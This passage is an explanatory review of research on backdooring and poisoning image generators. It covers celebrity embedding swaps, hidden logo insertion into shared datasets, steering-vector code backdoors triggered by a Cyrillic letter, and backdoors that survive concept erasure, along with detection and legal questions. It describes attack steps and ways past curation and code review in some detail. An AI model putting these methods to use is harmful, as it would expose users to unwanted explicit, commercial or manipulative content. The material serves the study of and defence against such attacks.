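A few months before the attack on mood, Roh, Yuan and Mao (2024), in *FAMEBIAS*, had used simpler arithmetic on embeddings to put a public figure into the picture. Roh had also worked on the word-pair attack by Naseh and colleagues. In *FAMEBIAS*, the trigger is a single word, usually an occupation such as "doctor". When it appears in a prompt, the attacker replaces its embedding with a weighted mixture

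α · e(person) + β · e(trigger)

where e(person) is the embedding of the public figure's name, e(trigger) is that of the trigger word, and α and β are weights. A larger α makes the person easier to recognise but can push the occupation out of the picture.

The team tried eight public figures and ten occupations on Stable Diffusion 2, and had LLaVA check the 960 pictures. It recognised the public figure in 53% of them and the occupation in 65%, but the results varied widely. LLaVA recognised Barack Obama in every picture for "doctor" and "judge" but hardly ever recognised the singer Shakira. It may have missed some successes, because human raters recognised her in a later set of pictures in which LLaVA did not. In the pictures meant to show Narendra Modi as a doctor, LLaVA always recognised Modi but never recognised a doctor.

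A famous face is a more explicit political payload than anything Naseh and colleagues tested, and easier to notice. Most people who ask for a doctor and get Barack Obama will immediately notice something odd, though they might think it is a quirk of the model. Once someone reports the face, the owner can erase that person from the model. When Roh and colleagues tried this, LLaVA no longer detected the public figures in any picture. But prompts with the trigger words then mostly produced colourful patterns, and the occupation was visible in only 8.75% of pictures.

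### Whether slanted pictures change what people think

Huang's team writes that users may be "subconsciously influenced by prolonged exposure to biased images". Their study did not test this, since it asked people to compare pictures and did not measure their opinions before or after. Other researchers have tested the effects of slanted pictures, but none of the experiments below used a tampered model.

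*AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2024) reports four survey experiments with people in the United States. Participants described the people in six AI-generated pictures, then answered a question such as what percentage of accountants are men. One group saw pictures that all fitted the stereotype, such as six male accountants, and another saw a mixed set. The researchers compared both groups with people who answered the question without seeing any pictures.

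The stereotyped pictures raised estimates of the share of men in a profession, the share of Middle Eastern men with beards and the share of Middle Eastern women with head coverings. They had no significant effect on estimates of the share of White people in a profession. The mixed pictures lowered all four estimates. *Inclusive content reduces racial and gender biases* (2024), which includes three experiments with 1,800 participants, reports a similar benefit from inclusive pictures in ordinary media.

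These results suggest that demographic payloads could have part of the effect attackers would hope for. Six pictures were enough to change people's estimates, and the stereotyped ones came from an ordinary copy of Stable Diffusion XL. However, participants had to note details such as each person's gender or facial hair, which probably made the pattern more obvious than it would be to somebody choosing an illustration. All six pictures also fitted the stereotype, whereas the tampered models that Naseh and colleagues tested on varied prompts produced their payloads only some of the time. Participants gave their estimates right after seeing the pictures, so the experiments cannot show whether the effect lasts.

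In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested a similar effect with pictures of financial managers, 85% of which showed White men. Before and after seeing them, 100 participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. A control group saw abstract patterns instead. The researchers report that the manager pictures increased participants' bias towards White men.

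In another of their experiments, participants saw 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the group looked more sad or more happy. They then saw the answer of an AI system that chose "more sad" too often. Over time, the participants' own first answers moved in the same direction. They called 49.9% of the groups more sad before working with the system and 56.3% while working with it, reaching 61.4% in the last round. In a separate task with moving dots, participants underestimated how much a biased algorithm had influenced them.

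The experiment on faces supports the idea that a slant can build up with repetition, and the experiment on dots suggests that people may not realise it. But in both, participants saw an AI system's answer to a question they were also answering. A generator that draws sadder people doesn't provide such an answer, so the results may not apply to it.

*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues, 2026) examined whether seeing AI-generated faces affects how people judge others. In a hiring exercise, 570 participants judged the same 12 real candidates. Among the applicants, some participants also saw eight AI-generated faces chosen for their attractiveness, while others saw photographs of ordinary people. Those who saw the AI-generated faces advanced 72.5% of the real candidates to an interview, compared with 77.4% for those who saw the ordinary photographs.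 They also rated the candidates as slightly less trustworthy. Retouched photographs had no such effect.

The difference is modest, about five percentage points, and the team deliberately chose unusually attractive faces. The faces also differed from the photographs in other ways, such as how polished they looked, so the cause is uncertain. Still, the result suggests that an unrequested slant in generated images can affect people who do not appear in them. Clean models also tend to produce attractive faces without being asked. Alvero and colleagues used prompts that never mentioned looks, and human raters found the faces from all 23 generators they compared more attractive than photographs of real people.

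Telling people that a picture comes from AI may not protect them. AlDahoul's team told some participants that the pictures were AI-generated and others that an artist had made them, and found no significant difference in their answers.

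## 2025: brand logos without any trigger

In March 2025, a month before Huang and colleagues published their attack on mood, *Silent Branding Attack* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) showed that a payload with a fixed look could also appear for any prompt. The attack makes generators add a chosen logo to all sorts of pictures, although neither the user's prompt nor the training captions mention it. Vice and colleagues had tied famous brands to words such as "coffee", but this attack needs no such word. The attacker does not modify the model directly, but alters the pictures in a dataset that somebody else then uses for training.

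The attacker has to hide the logo in the training data well enough that whoever trains the model doesn't notice it and throw the pictures out. But people who later see the model's pictures must still take in the logo to some degree, or the advertising may achieve nothing.

### A toy that nobody asked for

The idea came from an experiment in which Jang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion XL on pictures of one toy in many places and styles, with captions that did not describe the toy. The toy then consistently appeared in images generated from plain prompts such as "a cozy campfire scene".

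The training objective may explain this. The network learns to predict the noise in the whole picture, including the part showing the toy, with the caption as a clue. If the captions said "toy" whenever the toy was there, the network could link the toy to that word and leave it out of other pictures. When no caption mentions the toy, the network has no word to link it to and probably learns that pictures in general contain it.

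Naseh and colleagues used clean samples to tie their payload to two trigger words. Without such samples, the payload can appear in images generated from any prompt, which suits an advertiser because more people see the logo.

A logo is easier to hide in a dataset than a toy because it can be small and people are used to seeing logos on bags, shirts and signs.

### Blending a logo into existing pictures

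The attacker starts with somebody else's dataset and a few pictures of the logo. A program then does the rest in three stages:

1. **Learning the logo.** The attacker fine-tunes an image generator on the logo so that it can draw it.
2. **Finding a place for it.** The generator redraws each picture very slightly, several times, with an instruction to include the logo. The layout stays almost the same, but the logo gradually emerges where the generator finds it most natural. A detector records the location.
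3. **Painting it in.** The generator redraws only that spot, in the style of the rest of the picture, and then sharpens the details. If the detector cannot find the logo afterwards, the program tries again.

The logo should match the style of the image, because a yellow logo in a black-and-white picture would reveal the attack. The attacker can also exclude places where any change would be obvious, such as the title at the bottom of a tarot card. The method has trouble with smooth, single-coloured areas such as snowfields, where the logo either stands out or fails to appear.

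Jang and colleagues tested this on a collection of pictures made with Midjourney, which a developer might use to improve a model's general quality, and on a set of tarot cards, which a hobbyist might use to teach a model that style. People share both kinds of dataset on sites such as Hugging Face and Civitai, so an attacker could download one, add the logo and upload the altered copy.

The team invented eight logos and added six real ones that Stable Diffusion XL could not draw. The main results are averages over the invented logos. A clean model should almost never draw a logo that did not exist when it was trained, so these results avoid the problem with the Starbucks cups, which clean models already produced fairly often.

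### How often the logo appeared

The team mainly measured the logo inclusion rate, the share of generated pictures in which a detector finds the logo. They generated 100 pictures from varied prompts that the model had not seen in training. They also recorded how many epochs, or full passes through the training data, it took for the logo to first appear in a test batch of four pictures.

| Share of training pictures with the logo | Midjourney pictures: inclusion rate | First logo after | Tarot cards: inclusion rate | First logo after |
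|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10.5% | 28 epochs | 14.3% | 82 epochs |
| 50% | 25.6% | 20 epochs | 21.3% | 43 epochs |
| 100% | 45.0% | 10 epochs | 39.7% | 28 epochs |

Even when every training picture contained the logo, fewer than half of the generated pictures did. Some of the gap may come from the detector, which can miss a heavily stylised logo. It can also report a logo that is not there, so the true share could be higher or lower. When the team showed people and GPT-4o the logo and asked whether it appeared in the pictures the detector had flagged, both found it.

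The attack also worked on other generators. When every training picture contained the logo, Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced it in 27.6% of pictures after training on the Midjourney set and 44.9% after training on the tarot cards. For FLUX, a newer model, the rates were 23.9% and 33.9%. These rates are lower than for Stable Diffusion XL, but the team warns against direct comparison because the models differ in architecture and resolution. They also observed that FLUX drew the logo more clearly and blended it in better, so a lower rate does not necessarily mean a weaker advertisement.

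The poisoned models still did what their owners had trained them for. On the Midjourney data, the average CLIP score was 0.313 with poisoning and 0.314 without it. On the tarot cards, the similarity to the intended style was 0.872 with poisoning and 0.880 without it.

The obvious weakness of this attack is how much poisoned data it needs. The word-pair attack by Naseh and colleagues worked with 0.2% of the data poisoned. Jang and colleagues, who used no trigger, had to poison a quarter of the dataset to get the logo into one picture in ten. A quarter of LAION-400M would be about 100 million pictures, so this version of the attack makes sense only for someone who can replace a whole dataset. The most likely targets are the datasets that hobbyists and small companies download.

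### Using a trigger to poison less data

The team also tried two versions with a trigger. In one, they put the logo only on pictures of backpacks. In the other, they added "4K, high quality" to the captions of the poisoned pictures. Many people add that phrase to prompts to get better pictures, so these users would set off the payload without any help from the attacker.

| Share of training pictures with the logo | Inclusion rate, "backpack" | Inclusion rate, "4K, high quality" |
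|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.5% | 6.5% |
| 5% | 48.5% | 45.5% |
| 10% | 61.0% | 51.5% |
| 25% | 78.5% | 65.0% |

With 5% of the Midjourney data poisoned, prompts for a backpack produced the logo slightly more often than arbitrary prompts did with all of it poisoned. The attacker alters one-twentieth as many pictures, so the curator has far fewer chances to come across one.

In return, the logo reaches fewer people. If one prompt in 1,000 mentions a backpack, the logo would appear in about one picture in 2,000, compared with almost one in two for the fully poisoned model without a trigger. That might be enough for an attacker who sells backpacks, since the people who ask for backpacks are the ones worth reaching. The quality phrase is a compromise. If one user in ten types it, the logo would appear in about 4.6% of all pictures, on any subject.

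A trigger can also make the payload harder to find. An auditor who tries a few dozen random prompts would probably find the logo in a heavily poisoned model without a trigger, because it appears everywhere, but could easily miss a logo that appears only on backpacks.

### Spreading to a second model

A logo can spread from one model to another, because people post generated pictures online and developers collect pictures from the web to train new models. Jang and colleagues imitated this four times by fine-tuning a fresh model on pictures that a poisoned one had generated.

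| Trial | Poisoned model | Model trained on its pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 43% |
| 2 | 48% | 41% |
| 3 | 43% | 35% |
| 4 | 18% | 7% |

In the first three trials, the new model kept more than four-fifths of the original logo rate. In the fourth, where the original rate was low, it kept about two-fifths. A logo that starts out rare might therefore disappear after a few generations of models, though four trials are too few to show how rare it would have to be.

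Real training data would also mix pictures from the poisoned model with many others, which should dilute the logo. The spread still complicates clean-up, because pictures people have already made with the model stay in circulation even if a platform deletes the poisoned dataset. The people who shared them did not know they were advertising anything.

Two 2026 papers examine other routes. *Customization under Fire* looks at poisoned plug-ins, the small add-on files that people share to customise a generator. *Generate "Normal", Edit Poisoned* looks at attacks through image editing, in which a hidden hint adds the branding when somebody edits a picture that had looked normal.

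### Checking pictures one at a time

A curator's usual defence is to examine each picture and its caption, either automatically or by eye. Jang and colleagues tested both.

In the automatic check, the blended logo changed the CLIP score by 0.008 on average in both datasets. An attacker can allow for this by choosing pictures whose scores are already well above the cut-off. Even a crudely pasted logo changed the score by only 0.015 for the Midjourney pictures and 0.010 for the tarot cards. The check can barely detect logos of any kind, as was the case with red ties. *What's Pulling the Strings?* (2025) reports the same problem with covert advertisements in training data. Its detection tool also relies on how well text and picture match, and the advertisements changed the match too little for the tool to filter out such samples before training.

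For the visual inspection, the team showed participants 25 poisoned pictures, all with the same logo, and 25 originals. The team asked them whether each picture was suitable for training, asked about its quality, and told them to mark anything that looked manipulated. GPT-4o received the same task. As a baseline, the team also tested pictures with a logo of similar size pasted at a random spot.

- **People** easily caught the pasted logos. They rejected between 0.5% and 1.5% of the blended pictures and of the originals, in both datasets.
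- **GPT-4o** also caught the pasted logos. It rejected about 6% of the blended ones, which was slightly more than people did but close to the share of untouched pictures that it rejected by mistake.

A curator who removed every picture that GPT-4o rejected would lose a similar share of clean and poisoned pictures, and about 94% of the poisoned ones would remain. A stronger model might be better at spotting traces of editing, but it would still have no good reason to reject a well-drawn picture of a bag with a logo, because many real bags have them.

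The participants were also judging suitability, so someone could see a small emblem on a sail or a shield, think nothing of it, and correctly say that the picture was fit for training. The participants missed that the same emblem was in half of the pictures they saw. They might have noticed if the team had asked about it, but people judging pictures one by one have little reason to keep count.

### Checking many pictures together

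Jang and colleagues suggest judging pictures in sets, because the evidence lies in the repetition. When they showed GPT-4o several pictures at once and asked about the whole set, it could pick out the repeated pattern. Once it had found the logo in one picture, it consistently found it in later ones. They call this observation promising but leave an efficient version to future work, because processing many pictures at once takes a lot of computing.

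How large the sets must be depends on how much of the data the attacker has poisoned. A set can reveal a repetition only if it contains at least two poisoned pictures. For sets drawn at random, the chances are:

| Share of pictures with the logo | At least two in a set of 10 | At least two in a set of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 76% | almost 100% |
| 5% | 9% | 72% |
| 1% | 0.4% | 9% |

Even small sets should expose the trigger-free attack, because it needs a large share of the data. The versions with a trigger are harder to catch this way, but a curator could group the pictures by subject and by common caption phrases before dividing them up, without having to guess the trigger. A set of only backpacks, or of pictures whose captions all contain "4K, high quality", would then show the same emblem again and again.

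Whoever judges a set of images has to tell suspicious repetition from normal repetition. Every tarot card has a frame and a title, and a collection of street photographs will contain many real advertisements. Two poisoned pictures may also be too few to raise suspicion when the logo is small. An attacker could rotate several versions of a logo, or several logos, to make each one rarer, although the model would then see each less often and probably learn it less well.

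### Does an advertisement work if nobody notices it?

In the team's tests, the logo was hard to spot in the training data. It is visible in the generated pictures, and people recognised it when they knew what to look for. Nobody tested whether ordinary users of the poisoned model notice the logo without being told to look for it, or what they think of it if they do.

Users would probably notice the logo quite soon at the highest inclusion rate, 45%. If the logo appears independently in each picture, a user who generates four at a time has about a 61% chance of getting it in at least two of them, compared with about 6% at an inclusion rate of 10.5%. Repetition makes the logo easier to notice because an unfamiliar emblem on only one picture looks like the kind of meaningless detail that generators often invent.

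An advertiser might hope that the logo works on people who pay it no attention. Jang and colleagues cite a 1980 experiment by Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc in which people saw shapes too briefly to recognise them later but still tended to prefer them to new ones. The mere-exposure effect is psychologists' term for liking something more simply because of repeated exposure to it.

Researchers disagree about whether the mere-exposure effect requires awareness. *Exposure Is Not Enough* (2013) points out that participants in earlier experiments had seen the stimuli they were aware of for longer than the ones they were unaware of, and that shorter exposures themselves produce stronger effects. When the researchers made the exposure times equal, they found the effect only when participants were aware of the stimuli. The older view is still common. *Impact of Repeated Exposure to Polarized Health-Related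 News*, a more recent paper on dietary supplements, describes the effect as occurring even without conscious recognition.

Users can look at a logo in a generated picture for as long as they like, unlike the hidden shapes of 1980, so product placement in films and television is a closer comparison. *The effectiveness of brand placements* (Babin, Herrmann and colleagues, 2021) combined the existing studies and found that placements strongly affect whether people remember them, but have only small to modest effects on people's attitude to the brand and what they intend to buy. More prominent placements were remembered better but were no more persuasive. *Brand placement prominence* (2009) found that prominence can harm attitudes in some circumstances, and that a placement can influence attitudes and behaviour without people remembering it.

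These results are fairly encouraging for an attacker, since a discreet logo is less memorable but perhaps almost as persuasive. However, Babin and colleagues found that placements can change attitudes more when they are connected to the plot, and a logo that appears on a knight's shield in one picture and a traffic light in the next has no such connection.

Repetition also has limits. *Headlines win elections*, a 2023 study of invented news headlines, summarises earlier work in which repetition had reliable effects at about 10 presentations, though for some kinds of stimulus the effect can reverse at 30 or more. If 45% of a model's pictures contained the logo, a user would see it 10 times after about 22 pictures and 30 times after about 67. A daily user would pass both counts within a week or two. A lower rate could therefore be better for the advertiser as well as safer, although laboratory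 counts may not carry over to pictures seen over weeks.

The viewer's task may matter too. *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images* contrasts two groups of studies. In one, people see stimuli repeatedly and rate them only afterwards, and liking tends to rise. In the other, they judge the beauty of each picture as it comes, and ratings tend to fall with repetition. Picking the best of four generated pictures resembles the second group, because the person is judging as they go.

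*BRAND*, a database of logo ratings, reports a correlation of 0.72 between how familiar people find a logo and how much they like it. But people also become familiar with brands because they like and buy them, so the correlation cannot show how much of the liking comes from exposure. The main experiment also used invented logos that belonged to no company. Someone who came to like one would still have to connect it with a product before the advertiser earned anything.

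### Logos that nobody planted

Vice and colleagues had found that clean models already drew famous brands. Shen, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *CIDER*, describe a "brand bias" in untampered generators, which tend to draw dominant commercial brands when given generic prompts. *What's Pulling the Strings?* found that nearly all of the models it tested put Apple logos on some of their laptops, and that models differed widely in which brands they drew and how often.

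Both papers propose defenses that work after the model has been trained. Shen and colleagues use a detector to find branded content and a vision-language model to suggest a different prompt that steers the generator away from the brand without retraining. *What's Pulling the Strings?* suggests using a brand-recognition model to block pictures before the user gets them, but notes that such a model would struggle with a completely new brand.

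A recognition model would easily find a planted Apple logo, but the attacker could still blame the training data. An attacker who planted an unknown emblem could not use that excuse once someone had counted how often it appears in the generated images.

### Advertising that companies sell openly

Vice and colleagues imagined a provider that quietly sells space in its pictures. AI companies now sell advertising in the open, and the clearest example is a chat service. In 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT with some users in the United States. According to the Ukrainian news site Babel, in *OpenAI почала тестувати рекламу в ChatGPT. Як це працюватиме*, the company committed itself to several rules:

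- Advertisements appear below the answer as separate, labelled items, and do not influence the answer.
- Adults on the free plan and the cheaper Go plan see them. Subscribers to Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise do not.
- OpenAI can match advertisements to the topic of a conversation, such as groceries for someone looking for recipes, but advertisers receive only totals such as views and clicks.
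- Users can close an advertisement and find out why they are seeing it. On the free plan, they can turn advertisements off in exchange for fewer messages a day.

By the end of June, OpenAI had replaced the "Sponsored" label on ChatGPT ads with "Ad", MediaPost reported in *ChatGPT Ads To Compete With Google Maps* (2026). Search Engine Roundtable noted in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads Drops Sponsored Label For Ad Label* that the label had also moved from the top left of the box to the right side of each ad, and that such changes can greatly affect how many people click. In August, Southern (2026) reported in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* that the ad rules had changed four times since March.

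The formats are also becoming more varied. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which let a user who clicks on an advertisement talk to an agent that a business has paid for. *OpenAI is testing more ads in ChatGPT* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported a test of display advertisements in October. Later that month, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) described how a language model interprets what the user wants over several messages before an auction selects an advertisement.

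The basic difference from a planted logo is that OpenAI promises to keep the advertisement outside the answer. A company can label a separate box, but it is harder to label a coffee cup inside a picture. If a user saves the picture and posts it elsewhere, any label beside it will be left behind.

*Advertising in AI systems* (2025) describes how AI systems could place advertising inside their answers. If an interior designer asked a generator to re-imagine a room, it could fill the room with a particular firm's furniture. A coding assistant could recommend commercial software over a free alternative. Users would find such placements difficult to detect without disclosure.

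Detection research has so far concentrated on text. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (2026) tests how well detectors find advertisements that a language model blends into its answers when advertisers change their style to avoid detection. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) cites earlier work in which detectors found inserted advertisements with high precision, but notes that this evidence does not cover subtler steering, such as the way an answer frames a choice. A logo that appears in some pictures and matches their style is more like this subtler steering.

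### What disclosure rules can do about it

General advertising law already covers hidden advertisements. Under the US Federal Trade Commission's 2015 policy on deceptively formatted advertisements, an advertisement is deceptive if it misleads people about its nature or source. Under the European Union's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a commercial practice is misleading if the trader does not make its commercial purpose clear, the context does not reveal it, and the omission is likely to lead an average consumer to a decision they would not otherwise have made.

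The deal between X-Co and Y-Tech would probably fall under both, because one company pays the other without the user knowing. The two companies could comply by telling users that the burgers in their pictures are sponsored. This might do the brand little harm, since Babin and colleagues found that disclosing a placement made people remember it better but had no other effects. If that also holds for generated pictures, a brand that can pay for placement has little reason to hide it. It might still prefer secrecy if it expected users to leave a generator that put advertisements in their pictures, or if the provider would never agree to the deal.

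Poisoned data is a harder case for the law because the service that shows the logo has sold nothing and does not know about the arrangement, so it has nothing to disclose. The duty falls on whoever planted the logo, and a regulator would have to identify them from a dataset that anyone could have uploaded under any name. The company whose logo appears is the apparent beneficiary, but it could reply that a fan, a contractor or a competitor hoping to embarrass it had altered the pictures. Under the EU directive, the regulator would also have to show that the logo was likely to affect what people bought, and research on brand placement offers only modest support for this when the logo is small and most users barely notice it.

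## Up to 2026: explicit and violent images from models meant to withhold them

Nudity or gore that a user didn't ask for is much harder to overlook than a small logo on a bag. Because the picture reveals the attack, the attacker has to hide the trigger and the tampering. Developers and services also try to stop their generators from producing such pictures. The researchers who planted the hateful memes had also planted nude pictures in Stable Diffusion v2 but published no success rate. By 2026 other researchers had measured how well explicit and violent payloads worked on several newer generators.

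### Two barriers to unsafe pictures

Developers can remove explicit pictures from the training data so that the model doesn't learn to draw them well, or train a finished model to stop drawing a concept such as nudity, a method called concept erasure. Services can also add a safety filter outside the model.

*Buster* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared these barriers without any attack. It used sexual prompts from I2P, a collection of real user prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures, and measured how many of Stable Diffusion 1.4's unsafe pictures each barrier eliminated. The counts came from two detectors, NudeNet for exposed body parts and Q16 for inappropriate content in general.

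| Barrier | Unsafe pictures removed, by NudeNet's count | Unsafe pictures removed, by Q16's count | FID on ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Stable Diffusion 1.4) | – | – | 17.0 |
| Filtered training data (Stable Diffusion 2.1) | 65.4% | 25.0% | 16.1 |
| Stable Diffusion's built-in image checker | 78.9% | 40.6% | 17.8 |
| Concept erasure (a method called ESD) | 88.6% | 75.0% | 16.2 |

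All three barriers let some pictures through even when nobody had tampered with the model. A backdoor further weakens the barrier inside the model, because the attacker can teach the model the missing content or keep a hidden way to produce it. The backdoor also gets past a prompt filter, but not past a filter on finished pictures. However, Zhao and colleagues point out that anyone who runs an open model can remove that filter from the code.

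### A backdoor in the program code

A published model consists of weights (the numbers it learned in training) and program code that combines those weights with the user's prompt. Most of the attacks so far changed the weights. In July 2026, Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues put the backdoor in the code instead (*Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*). Researchers had already built such architectural backdoors, mainly for models that sort pictures into categories.

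The attacker adds a few lines to the code of the text encoder, together with a stored set of numbers called a steering vector. The encoder then computes

h′ = h + T · s

where h is its normal internal representation of the prompt, s is the steering vector, and T is 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. Without the trigger, the extra term is zero and the model behaves as before. With the trigger, the representation shifts towards nudity or violence, whichever the attacker chose.

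The attacker computes the steering vector much as Huang and colleagues computed the shift that made pictures gloomier, but uses prompts with and without the unsafe content. The attacker adds the vector to the prompt's representation instead of replacing it, which can preserve much of the scene the user described. The attacker needs no poisoned pictures, doesn't retrain the model and has no access to the service that later uses it.

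### How often the unsafe content appeared

The team tested Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX-1. The trigger was a Cyrillic "o" in an otherwise English prompt, a kind of trigger Struppek and colleagues used in 2022. The team used InstructBLIP, a vision-language model, to check whether each picture contained nudity or violence.

The table gives the share of pictures with the unsafe content for two of the four prompt sets. One has 10,481 everyday captions from COCO. The other has 463 prompts from a collection that researchers originally wrote to attack image generators, with the unsafe wording cleaned up.

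| Generator | Payload | COCO captions, without → with trigger | Cleaned-up attack prompts, without → with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Nudity | 0.3% → 19.3% | 2.4% → 68.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Violence | 0.0% → 27.0% | 0.0% → 78.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Nudity | 0.6% → 46.9% | 7.8% → 71.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Violence | 0.0% → 52.4% | 0.4% → 87.5% |
| FLUX-1 | Nudity | 0.8% → 90.5% | 7.8% → 95.7% |
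| FLUX-1 | Violence | 0.0% → 91.4% | 0.0% → 99.6% |

The newer generators were more vulnerable. Briglia and colleagues suggest that the additional text encoder in these models, a large language model called T5, may amplify the effect. The comparison can't confirm this, because they also applied the vector more strongly to FLUX-1 after a weaker setting gave inconsistent results. Filtered training data may help explain the low rate of nudity on Stable Diffusion 2.1, but its rate of violence was also low, so filtering is probably not the whole reason.

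The 90.5% nudity rate on FLUX-1 also suggests that the attack often changes the subject of a picture. Many COCO captions describe food, traffic or animals and mention no people, so the model must often be adding them, unless many of InstructBLIP's detections were wrong.

The team reports no FID or CLIP scores for the image generators, because a prompt without the trigger should give the same picture as before. For two models that answer questions about pictures, the team measured accuracy on ordinary questions and found no change. Unchanged behavior without the trigger helps the attacker, because it avoids the side effects that could give away some earlier attacks.

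### Scanning the weights and reading the code

The attacker stores the new numbers, including the steering vector and the trigger's identifier, separately from the model's trainable weights, which still match the official release. A scan for suspicious changes to existing weights would therefore miss the backdoor, but a complete comparison of the model's files should reveal the extra entries. Further training doesn't remove the trigger check, because the check has no trainable parts.

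The backdoor is visible in the code, but people may not spot it. Briglia and colleagues tested whether 14 machine-learning practitioners would: one master's student, ten PhD students and three people from industry. Each received a clean and a tampered version of the code for two models, Qwen3-VL and BLIP. The added lines made up about 1% to 1.5% of each tampered file.

The participants first had 15 minutes to choose the version they preferred, with no warning about backdoors. Eight of the 14 chose the tampered Qwen3-VL code and ten chose the tampered BLIP code. Nobody raised a security concern. The team then explained in general terms what kind of backdoor might be present and gave them five more minutes. One person found the backdoor in Qwen3-VL, and nobody found the one in BLIP. Several people marked harmless code as suspicious.

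The study is small, and five minutes is a short time for a security review. However, the participants were given only the relevant files, which a real reviewer would have to find among many others. Neither model generates images, but the team altered the generators' text encoders in a similar way, so that code is probably about as hard to read.

An automatic line-by-line comparison with the official code should work much better than reading the code, because it shows every added line. A service could also load the weights into its own trusted copy of the code, so the backdoor would never run. Neither method helps with a new model that has no official version. Many legitimate models on Hugging Face come with custom code, and users have to let that code run to load them.

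### Generators with several text encoders

The first attacks on text encoders targeted versions of Stable Diffusion that had only one encoder. Stable Diffusion 3 combines the outputs of three encoders, two based on CLIP and one on T5. If an attacker tampers with only one, the clean encoders might cancel out the payload.

In *Tuning Just Enough*, Chen, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested this by training each encoder separately with Struppek and colleagues' method, then trying every combination of clean and tampered encoders. The table shows the smallest combination that worked about as well as tampering with all three.

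| Payload | Example | Encoders the attacker had to change | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace one object | A dog becomes a cat | The larger CLIP encoder | 100% |
| Change the style | The picture becomes pixel art | Both CLIP encoders | 100% |
| Change an action | Pointing at an animal becomes touching it | Both CLIP encoders | 76% |
| Replace the whole picture | Any prompt gives a white teapot | All three | 98% |

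The payloads carried over to the newer design, but some needed more tampering than others. The attack replaced the whole picture 70% of the time when both CLIP encoders were tampered with and T5 was left clean. Tampering with all three encoders did not raise the success rate for changing an action, perhaps because the text encoders only partly determine how people and animals interact in a picture.

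Attacking larger encoders didn't take much more compute. Chen and colleagues achieved similar success by training add-ons with less than 0.2% as many parameters as the three encoders combined. FID on ordinary captions was 24.3 to 25.0 with the add-ons and 24.5 for the clean model.

None of these payloads was explicit. The closest to a violent one was a soldier fighting in a war, one of five targets for replacing the whole picture, and the team reports only an average over the five. Producing an explicit picture unrelated to the prompt would also mean replacing the whole picture, so a developer could probably weaken the attack by taking even one encoder from a trusted source. Adding blood to an existing scene is more like changing an object or a style, and might need fewer tampered encoders. The results of Briglia and colleagues don't settle this, because they tampered with the CLIP encoders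 and also with T5 in generators that had it.

### Payloads that survive concept removal

A well-meaning company could download a tampered model, use concept erasure to stop it from generating nudity, and then offer it to the public. In *Erased but Not Forgotten*, Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2025) tested whether the backdoor survives the erasure.

Concept erasure usually weakens the connection between a word, such as "nudity", and the images it produces. In a backdoored model, an attacker has already connected a secret trigger to the same images, and erasure based on the concept's name can leave that connection intact. Some newer methods search for other ways to produce the images, but they may not find the trigger.

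The team planted a backdoor for nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4, applied one of six erasure methods and generated pictures from 931 sexual prompts with the trigger added. They used NudeNet to count exposed body parts in the pictures. The table compares these counts with those from a clean model after the same erasure. The attack shown is the team's most persistent, which spreads its changes across the whole denoising network.

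| Erasure method | Exposed body parts, clean model | Exposed body parts, backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 83 | 897 |
| ESD | 197 | 820 |
| MACE | 45 | 315 |
| RECE | 52 | 819 |
| Receler | 34 | 131 |
| AdvUnlearn | 18 | 38 |

On average, the backdoor led to about seven times as many exposed body parts. Only the last three methods in the table were designed to resist attempts to recover the concept, and two of them limited the increase. But RECE had the largest relative increase, nearly 16-fold. The attack also worked on FLUX, where the counts rose from 275 to 761 after ESD and from 245 to 702 after UCE.

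An attacker with no access to the model can try the same attack by poisoning its training data. When 1% of the training pairs linked the trigger to the unwanted pictures, the average count of body parts rose from 72 to 156. This route was less reliable, since after two of the six methods the poisoned model's images showed fewer body parts than the clean model's.

The results show that someone who knows the trigger can recover much of what the erasure removed. Because these prompts asked for sexual content, the results don't show that innocent prompts would produce nude pictures. The counts are of body parts, and one picture can contain several.

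The team's test with celebrities shows why the company in this example could miss the problem. After RECE had removed a celebrity from a backdoored model, the person's name produced a recognisable picture 8.8% of the time, while the trigger produced one 79.7% of the time. A tester who tried only the name would probably conclude that the removal had worked. The 8.8% is a faint clue, because the name worked only 0.1% of the time on a clean model after the same treatment. But the tester would need that clean model for comparison.

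Backdoors in the text encoder mostly failed this test. For celebrities, they succeeded less than 10% of the time against five of the six concept-removal methods. Those five change the denoising network, which comes after the encoder, so the trigger still produced an embedding for the celebrity but the network no longer drew that person. Against AdvUnlearn, which changes the encoder itself, the trigger worked 44% of the time. Concept removal might therefore also weaken the code backdoor, which works through the text encoder too, but Briglia and colleagues did not test this.

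### Backdoors that block unsafe pictures

A defender can use the same techniques to block unsafe pictures. Struppek and colleagues had already made an encoder ignore words associated with nudity, but other descriptions of nude people still produced such images. Buster, a method from Zhao and colleagues, tries to prevent this by using the meaning of a prompt as the trigger. The team trained the text encoder to treat unsafe prompts as "A photo of a cute cat". They also trained it on pairs of similar prompts with opposite meanings, so that a request for a sign forbidding people to run naked would still produce a sign.

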